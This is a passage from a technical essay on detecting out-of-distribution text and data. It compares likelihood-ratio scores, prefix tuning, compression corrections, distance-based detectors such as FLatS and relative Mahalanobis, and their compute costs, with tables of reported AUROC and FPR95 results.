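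The background model must also receive the same surrounding text as the deployed model. If only the deployed model receives a page of instructions before each request, the ratio will partly measure the effect of those instructions. To save compute, the background model can process the page once and reuse the stored result for every request.

### When someone else hosts the model

Using a hosted model can make the ratio impossible to compute at a reasonable price, because the method needs the probability of each token in a text that the user supplies. A provider may return only the generated answer, or only the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. Those probabilities would give the foreground model's score for an answer given its question, but the ratio also needs the pretrained model's probability for the same answer, which that model would not have generated.

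If the provider lists the most probable next tokens, the operator can work around this by sending every beginning of the text separately and looking up the token that actually comes next. For a 100-token question, this takes 100 calls and nearly 5,000 tokens of input. It also fails whenever the actual token is too improbable to be listed, and such tokens are often the ones that reveal an unfamiliar question. A company that expects to need the ratio would do better to choose models whose weights it can run itself.

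### Objections to the cost in print

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, criticise a 2018 OOD detection method by Vyas and colleagues for its "high computational overhead in training redundant models". That method randomly splits the training classes into two groups, treats one group as OOD, and trains a detector to separate the groups by how uncertain its predictions are. It repeats this with other splits and combines all the detectors. The criticism is about training these detectors, not about the likelihood ratio. Zhou and colleagues also note that the method can't be used with only two classes.

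Their objection to redundant models applies only partly to the likelihood ratio. Training 20 background models and keeping one does produce redundant models. Using an existing pretrained model as the background requires no extra training, but the detector has to run that model every time it scores an input. Zhou and colleagues avoid both the extra training and the extra computation by training the classifier so that inputs of the same class end up close together in its internal features and different classes end up far apart. They then compute the OOD score from the classifier itself.

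Two other papers object to the ratio directly. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* objects to the extra settings to tune, but this does not apply to a pretrained background model. Jin and colleagues object to running a second model, because a second GPT-2 brought little or no improvement over the per-token likelihood from one. That is little benefit for an operator who has to load a second model only for the detector, though it might be acceptable for one who already runs both.

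## Can the same detection be had without a second full model?

An operator can often get the same detection without a second full model, either by storing one set of weights and still computing the exact ratio, or by computing a similar ratio from the features of a classifier that already runs. On requests to voice assistants, where developers have intent labels, the classifier-based ratio can match pairs of language models while using a small fraction of the computing resources. Like those pairs, both methods still have difficulty detecting unseen classes of otherwise similar text.

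### One set of weights, two passes

Zhang and colleagues made their foreground models with LoRA, which adds a correction to some of the pretrained weight matrices. For a layer with weights W and input u, the two models compute

- foreground: Wu + BAu
- background: Wu

Fine-tuning changes only A and B, which are thin matrices. Skipping the BAu term gives the pretrained model again, so both models can share one copy of W. If A and B have rank 16 and correct two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers, they have about 8.4 million parameters in total and take 17 MB. Computing the ratio between two 7-billion-parameter models then takes a little over 14 GB instead of 28 GB, and is exactly as accurate as using two separate copies.

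Detection still takes two passes, because the correction changes the input to every later layer. But the processor can run both passes together, reading W only once. For a seven-token request, this brings the delay back down from about 28 milliseconds to about 14. None of this helps if the developers changed all the weights, as MetaMath's did.

Ouyang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On Prefix-tuning for Lightweight Out-of-distribution Detection*, share the weights in another way. They freeze the smallest GPT-2 and train a prefix, a list of about 300 vectors that they place in front of the text at every layer. The tokens that follow can draw on these vectors as if they were earlier text. Training chooses the vectors that make the in-distribution sentences most probable. The score, called PTO, is the ratio with the prefix switched on for the foreground and off for the background:

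log p(x; prefix on) − log p(x; prefix off)

The table compares it with other scores on CLINC150 and on distinguishing IMDB film reviews from Yelp reviews. The energy score adds up the exponentials of a classifier's raw label scores.

| Score | Trained parameters | CLINC150, AUROC | CLINC150, FPR95 | IMDB against Yelp, AUROC | IMDB against Yelp, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, two LSTMs | 3.7 or 71 million | 0.902 | 37.1% | 0.908 | 40.5% |
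| Likelihood per token, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.907 | 32.3% | 0.889 | 41.7% |
| PTO | 10 million | 0.928 | 27.8% | 0.993 | 2.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, BERT trained with labels | 110 million | 0.974 | 10.5% | 0.970 | 11.7% |
| Energy score, BERT trained with labels | 110 million | 0.976 | 10.2% | 0.765 | 53.8% |

PTO beats the other two scores that don't use labels. The background pass contributes to this, because the same prefix without the subtraction had an FPR95 of 38.4% on CLINC150. On the reviews, PTO's lead over a single GPT-2 is less certain, because Arora and colleagues got 0.987 from a GPT-2 of the same size on film reviews against Yelp, far above the 0.889 here. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test the ratio with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, so their results don't show whether using a prefix instead loses any accuracy.

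A BERT classifier of similar size, trained with labels, does much better than PTO on CLINC150 and needs one pass instead of two. PTO does better on the reviews, as one would expect for a background shift.

Ouyang and colleagues justify their score by Bayes' rule, which makes the probability that a text is in-distribution proportional to p(x | in-distribution)/p(x). They use the frozen GPT-2 to estimate p(x). But GPT-2 models its pretraining text, which differs from the requests an assistant receives, so the pretrained model is still a stand-in for the OOD distribution, as it was for Zhang and colleagues.

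### Prefixes for labels and for known outliers

If labels are available, Ouyang and colleagues train a separate prefix for each one and use the prefix that gives the text the highest likelihood:

max over y of log p(x; prefix for y) − log p(x; prefix off)

If the labels are equally common, this estimates the logarithm of the highest p(y | x), up to a constant. A classifier's maximum softmax probability also estimates the highest p(y | x), but the softmax forces the probabilities of the known labels to add up to 1. Here p(x) covers text of every kind, so all the known labels can be improbable at once.

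Dividing the 300 vectors among CLINC150's 150 intents gives each intent two. In-distribution sentences still became much easier to predict, with their average log-perplexity falling from 3.01 to 2.23, and the AUROC rose from 0.928 to 0.943. Each request takes 150 foreground passes and one background pass, about 75 times as many passes as plain PTO. The generative classifier of Gangal and colleagues runs its LSTM only once for all the labels. With only two labels, as for the film reviews, the PTO extension needs three passes and raises the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.996.

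A prefix can also improve the background. Ouyang and colleagues trained one on the 250 off-topic requests that CLINC150 supplies for training, and the AUROC rose to 0.954 with only two passes. Using both extensions gave 0.967, below the 0.974 that the BERT classifier reached without any off-topic examples.

Many of the errors come from how requests begin. About 6% of in-distribution requests start with "can you", and so do about 7% of the off-topic ones. GPT-2 scores these words before it processes the topic, so they add the same amount to the score of an off-topic request as to that of an in-distribution one. Any ratio between left-to-right models has this weakness, and it matters most for short requests, which have few later words to outweigh the opening.

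### Compressed length as the background

A file compressor can replace the background model altogether. This is the complexity correction, which adds the compressed length L(x), in bits, to the foreground log-likelihood:

log₂ p_f(x) + L(x)

The operator doesn't need to train, store or tune a second network. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* tested detection without one, using the image compressor FLIF and two generative models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the AUROC.

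| OOD images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, with compressor | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, with compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

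On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, PixelCNN++ with a compressor matches the AUROC of 0.931 that Ren and colleagues got with two networks. The compressor barely improves PixelCNN++'s detection of CIFAR-100, whose photographs are about as complex as the training images, and it worsens detection of TinyImageNet.

The result for noise is better than the 0.490 reported for a VAE trained on clothing. One possible reason is that a compressor never uses much more than the original 8 bits per pixel value, even for random noise. If the generative model uses far more than that, most of the evidence remains after the correction. The VAE may have given noise a less extreme score.

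The paper suggests using other compressors for text but tests only images. Compressors would probably work poorly on short requests. DEFLATE, the method behind zip files, saves space mainly by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier occurrences, and a short request has almost no repeated strings. On such input, DEFLATE normally uses a fixed code with 8 bits for each ordinary character. Its implied background model is then uniform over characters, so it can correct only for length.

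The correction is also too strong. In the earlier examples, the log-likelihoods were −4.5 for "set an alarm" and −24.0 for "fix a pot of coffee".

| Request | Characters | Foreground, bits | Compressed length, bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set an alarm | 12 | −6.5 | 96 | 89.5 |
| fix a pot of coffee | 19 | −34.6 | 152 | 117.4 |

(The lengths leave out a small constant that is the same for both requests.) Plain likelihood ranks the two correctly, but the corrected score makes the coffee request look more familiar because it has seven more characters. Dividing the score by the number of characters restores the correct order, but the score then ranks requests exactly as likelihood per character does, so the compressor adds nothing. A compressor with built-in statistics of English could do better, but it would in effect be a small language model.

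### Markov chains for DNA

DNA has only four letters, so a very simple model can capture much of what confounds the likelihood. Bai, Ren and Sun, in *MLR-OOD*, use a Markov chain, in which the probability of each letter depends on at most the few letters before it. The score is

log max over k of p_k(x) − log p_Markov(x)

where p_k is an LSTM trained on class k alone. The chain's job is to measure how complex the read itself is. In the simplest case, it ignores order and uses only the shares of the four letters. Subtracting its log-likelihood then removes the advantage that an uneven mix of letters can bring, such as the 47 bits for a 250-base read with a GC-content of 75%.

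Bai and colleagues object that tuning the substitution rate and L2 penalty in Ren and colleagues' ratio requires unfamiliar bacteria, whereas a laboratory might encounter viruses or human DNA instead. The background Bai and colleagues use has neither setting. They also built new test sets from 1,295 viral genomes and 818 plasmids (small DNA molecules separate from a cell's chromosome), and report notably higher accuracy than the two-LSTM ratio. GC-content somewhat biased the older ratio on viruses and plasmids, but theirs was robust to it on almost all the datasets.

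The method doesn't save compute, though. It removes the background LSTM but needs one foreground LSTM for each class, so a read from the bacterial benchmark goes through ten networks instead of two. Bai and colleagues also found that the highest class likelihood was already a strong score without any background model, so the Markov chain isn't the only source of the improvement. When they replaced the foreground LSTMs with Markov chains as well, which would have taken little compute, the AUROC on bacteria fell to around 0.6.

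*The Naïve Bayes Classifier++ as an Out-of-Distribution Detector of Novel Taxa* reduces computation further by using no background model. It flags reads by their log-likelihoods under a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the pieces of a sequence as independent. The thresholds that separated known from unknown reads stayed consistent as the reference database grew, so a laboratory would not need to reset them after every update.

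### A ratio of distances to neighbours

A classifier turns each text into a list of numbers, called features, just before it predicts a label. If familiar texts have features close to those of the training data, a detector can estimate densities from the distances between features. The classifier has already computed the features, so this needs no further pass through a model.

The K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) score scales each list of features to length 1 and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example. Lin and Gu show that this distance, like the Mahalanobis distance, estimates only the in-distribution density. It therefore has the same gap as plain likelihood. Their method, FLatS, adds a second distance, to the k-th nearest of a set of Wikipedia texts. Written so that a low value points to OOD, the score is

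α × d_k(z; Wikipedia) − d_k(z; training data)

where z is the scaled feature list, k is 10 and α is 0.5. A text scores low if it is far from the training data and close to Wikipedia. The classifier was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and the table gives the AUROC. Banking77 contains customers' questions to a bank, and its OOD questions are about banking too.

| Score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | Banking77 | SNIPS |
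|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.957 | 0.754 | 0.834 | 0.792 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.926 | 0.943 |
| KNN distance | 0.975 | 0.997 | 0.927 | 0.944 |
| FLatS | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.939 | 0.980 |

The background set helps on every dataset, but the gain is large only on SNIPS. On Banking77, the FPR95 falls from 42.0% to 40.0%, perhaps because banking questions are all roughly the same distance from Wikipedia. Subtracting the Wikipedia distance also reduced the FPR95 of every other score Lin and Gu tried on CLINC150, including the maximum softmax probability.

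Zhang and colleagues' ratio between two 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.917 on CLINC150, 0.994 on ROSTD and 0.993 on SNIPS. FLatS scores much higher on CLINC150, about the same on ROSTD and slightly lower on SNIPS. The comparison is rough, because FLatS benefits from labels and the SNIPS splits may differ. Baselines also vary a lot between papers. For example, RoBERTa's maximum softmax probability scores 0.754 on ROSTD here but 0.993 in Podolskiy and colleagues' tests. None of these papers compares methods at equal compute, but if a small classifier with labels can match two very large models, a comparison at equal compute would hardly favour the large ones.

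The added computation and memory depend on how many examples the detector searches. Searching ROSTD's 30,521 training requests, with 768 features each, takes about 3% of the computation that a 110-million-parameter classifier uses on a seven-token request. Searching a million Wikipedia texts one by one would take as much computation as the classifier itself, and storing their features would take 1.5 GB. An approximate search would be much faster.

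Lin and Gu present FLatS as a principled form of the Neyman–Pearson test, but the formula doesn't quite match their own analysis. They show that the density is roughly proportional to the distance raised to the power −(m − 1), where m is the number of features. The density ratio therefore depends on the ratio of a text's distances from Wikipedia and from the training data, whereas FLatS subtracts one distance from the other. The two can rank texts differently. Suppose one text is 0.1 from the training data and 0.3 from Wikipedia, and another is 0.4 and 1.0 away. The first has the higher distance ratio (3 against 2.5) but, with the Wikipedia distance weighted by 0.5, the lower FLatS score (0.05 against 0.10). FLatS may still be a good detector, as the results suggest, but the optimality theorem doesn't apply to it even if Wikipedia perfectly represents OOD text.

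### A ratio of two Gaussians

Relative Mahalanobis distance is closer to a true likelihood ratio. The ordinary version fits a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve, to the features of each class. The classes have separate means μ_k but share one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The distance from features z to class k is

MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

and the detector uses the distance to the nearest class. Ren, Fort and colleagues also fit one Gaussian to all the training data, ignoring the labels, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. They subtract the distance to it:

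RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD_0(z)

For D features, the log-density of a Gaussian is

log p_k(z) = −½ MD_k(z) − ½ log det Σ − (D/2) log 2π

and log p_0(z) has the same form with Σ₀. Subtracting the two gives

log p_k(z) − log p_0(z) = −½ RMD_k(z) + ½ (log det Σ₀ − log det Σ)

The last term is the same for every input and every class, so ranking inputs or classes from smallest to largest relative distance gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest log-likelihood ratio. In this ratio, the class Gaussian is the foreground model and the Gaussian for all the data is the background model.

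The subtraction removes the effect of features that don't distinguish the classes. Suppose two classes have means of +5 and −5 on one feature, each with a variance of 1, so the background Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. On 50 other features, both classes and the background have the same distribution. In the table, the familiar text is at 5.5 on the first feature but happens to be unusual on the other 50. The OOD text is at 0 on the first feature and at least as close to the mean as typical text on the others.

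| Text | First feature, to nearest class | Shared features | Total to nearest class | Total to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.25 | 60 | 60.25 | 61.16 | −0.91 |
| OOD | 25 | 34 | 59 | 34 | 25 |

The plain distance puts the OOD text slightly closer to the training data. The relative distance cancels the shared features and separates the two easily. Ren, Fort and colleagues ran a similar simulation, in which the AUROC rose from 0.831 to 1.000. In real image features, they found that about 120 directions separated familiar from unfamiliar photographs, while the rest mostly added noise to the total.

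On text, the benefit depends on whether the classifier has been fine-tuned. With features from a pretrained BERT on CLINC150, subtracting the background raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.979 with the plain distance and 0.976 with the relative one. Ren, Fort and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help to separate classes, so little remains to subtract. Replacing the Gaussians with more flexible density models did not help. On photographs of unseen classes, it lowered the AUROC from 0.810 to 0.783.

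*Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that the relative distance relies on statistical assumptions that often don't carry over to other datasets, and that it works less well when there are many features. With 768 features, for example, the covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a small training set.

Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance assume that features follow a Gaussian. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the length of the feature vector varies too much between inputs for a Gaussian to fit. Scaling every vector to length 1, as the KNN score does, consistently improved these detectors across 44 image models. The scaling takes almost no computation, so it would be worth trying on text.

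### Distances from a model that nobody fine-tuned

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* detects out-of-distribution text using distances in a pretrained RoBERTa's embedding space, without a background model or fine-tuning. The method detected text from other datasets almost perfectly, but it did much worse on unseen categories of news. This table shows the AUROC.

| In-distribution and OOD data | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | KNN, pretrained | KNN, fine-tuned |
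|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, sentence pairs (RTE) | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| News, unseen categories of news | 0.550 | 0.877 | 0.816 | 0.925 |

A pretrained encoder puts all the newsgroup posts in one tight cluster, well away from other kinds of text. The average angle between two class centres is only 1.5 degrees. Fine-tuning widens this angle to about 91 degrees, and OOD texts end up between the classes. For unseen categories of news, the pretrained clusters of familiar and unfamiliar articles overlap almost completely, so a detector needs fine-tuning to separate them.

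An operator can't choose the better features without knowing which kind of OOD text will arrive. Using the pretrained features also doubles the compute, because the deployed classifier normally has fine-tuned weights and the detector has to run the original encoder separately. Using the frozen encoder for both jobs avoids the second pass but makes the classifier less accurate. Training only a new output layer gave an accuracy of 61%, while fine-tuning the whole network gave 86%.

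Stopping training early is a compromise. When the researchers trained RoBERTa further on the newsgroup posts and then fine-tuned it to classify them, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance for detecting the sentence pairs fell from 0.955 after one pass over the data to 0.919 after ten.

### Training the classifier to leave room

To separate the known classes in the classifier's features, Zhou and colleagues add two penalties to the usual classification loss. For an input with features h_i, these are

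- the average of ‖h_i − h_p‖² over inputs p of the same class
- the average of max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²) over inputs n of other classes

The first pulls inputs of the same class together, and the second pushes inputs of different classes apart until their squared distance reaches the margin ξ, the largest squared distance between two inputs of the same class in the current batch. The detector then uses the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, so the deployed system needs no more computing resources than before.

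With RoBERTa-large and four in-distribution datasets, the average AUROC on text from other tasks rose from 0.985 to 0.995, and FPR95 fell from 7.3% to 1.7%. Classification accuracy hardly changed. A standard contrastive loss did not help and gave an FPR95 of 10.5%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the weak training signal that loss gives once the classes are moderately far apart.

The gain nearly disappears when the OOD text comes from a class withheld from the same dataset. On newsgroup topics, AUROC rose from 0.772 to 0.785, with an FPR95 of 72.7%. On question types, it rose from 0.755 to 0.766, while FPR95 got worse. No tested method reached an AUROC of 0.80 on either dataset. So even when the known classes are well separated, a new class may not fall in the gaps between them.

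### One classifier instead of two models

In principle, a binary classifier can compute the ratio without modelling text at all. Train it to tell in-distribution text from background text, using equal numbers of each, and let D(x) be the probability it gives to "in-distribution". By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier has

D(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + p_b(x)]

which rearranges to

log [D(x) / (1 − D(x))] = log p_in(x) − log p_b(x)

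If the classifier gives a text a 0.9 probability of being in-distribution, for example, the in-distribution density is nine times the background density. With unequal numbers of examples, the left-hand side gains a constant, which doesn't affect rankings. The deployed classifier could produce this score through one extra output, with almost no extra computation.

The formula holds only for a perfect classifier, and training does little to make a real one accurate beyond its training examples. Suppose the background text consists of requests with half their words replaced at random. The classifier can separate nearly all of them from real requests by detecting broken grammar. Its loss is then close to zero, so learning which topics belong to the assistant would hardly reduce it. "Fix a pot of coffee" is grammatical, so the classifier could accept it with high confidence. A language model trained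 on the assistant's requests is trained to predict every word, so it learns that "coffee" is rare in them. Ren and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the poor results of their own binary classifier.

Natural text is a harder background, but it can also give the classifier a shortcut. A classifier trained to separate requests from Wikipedia text could learn only to recognise questions and commands, and so could wrongly accept the coffee request as in-distribution because it is a command.

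Examples close to the real off-topic requests avoid much of this problem. Ouyang and colleagues also improved the ordinary BERT classifier by training it to give the 250 off-topic training requests from CLINC150 different energy scores from in-distribution requests. This lowered its FPR95 slightly, from 10.2% to 8.2%. Those examples came from the same collection as the test requests, so an assistant facing other kinds of request might gain less.
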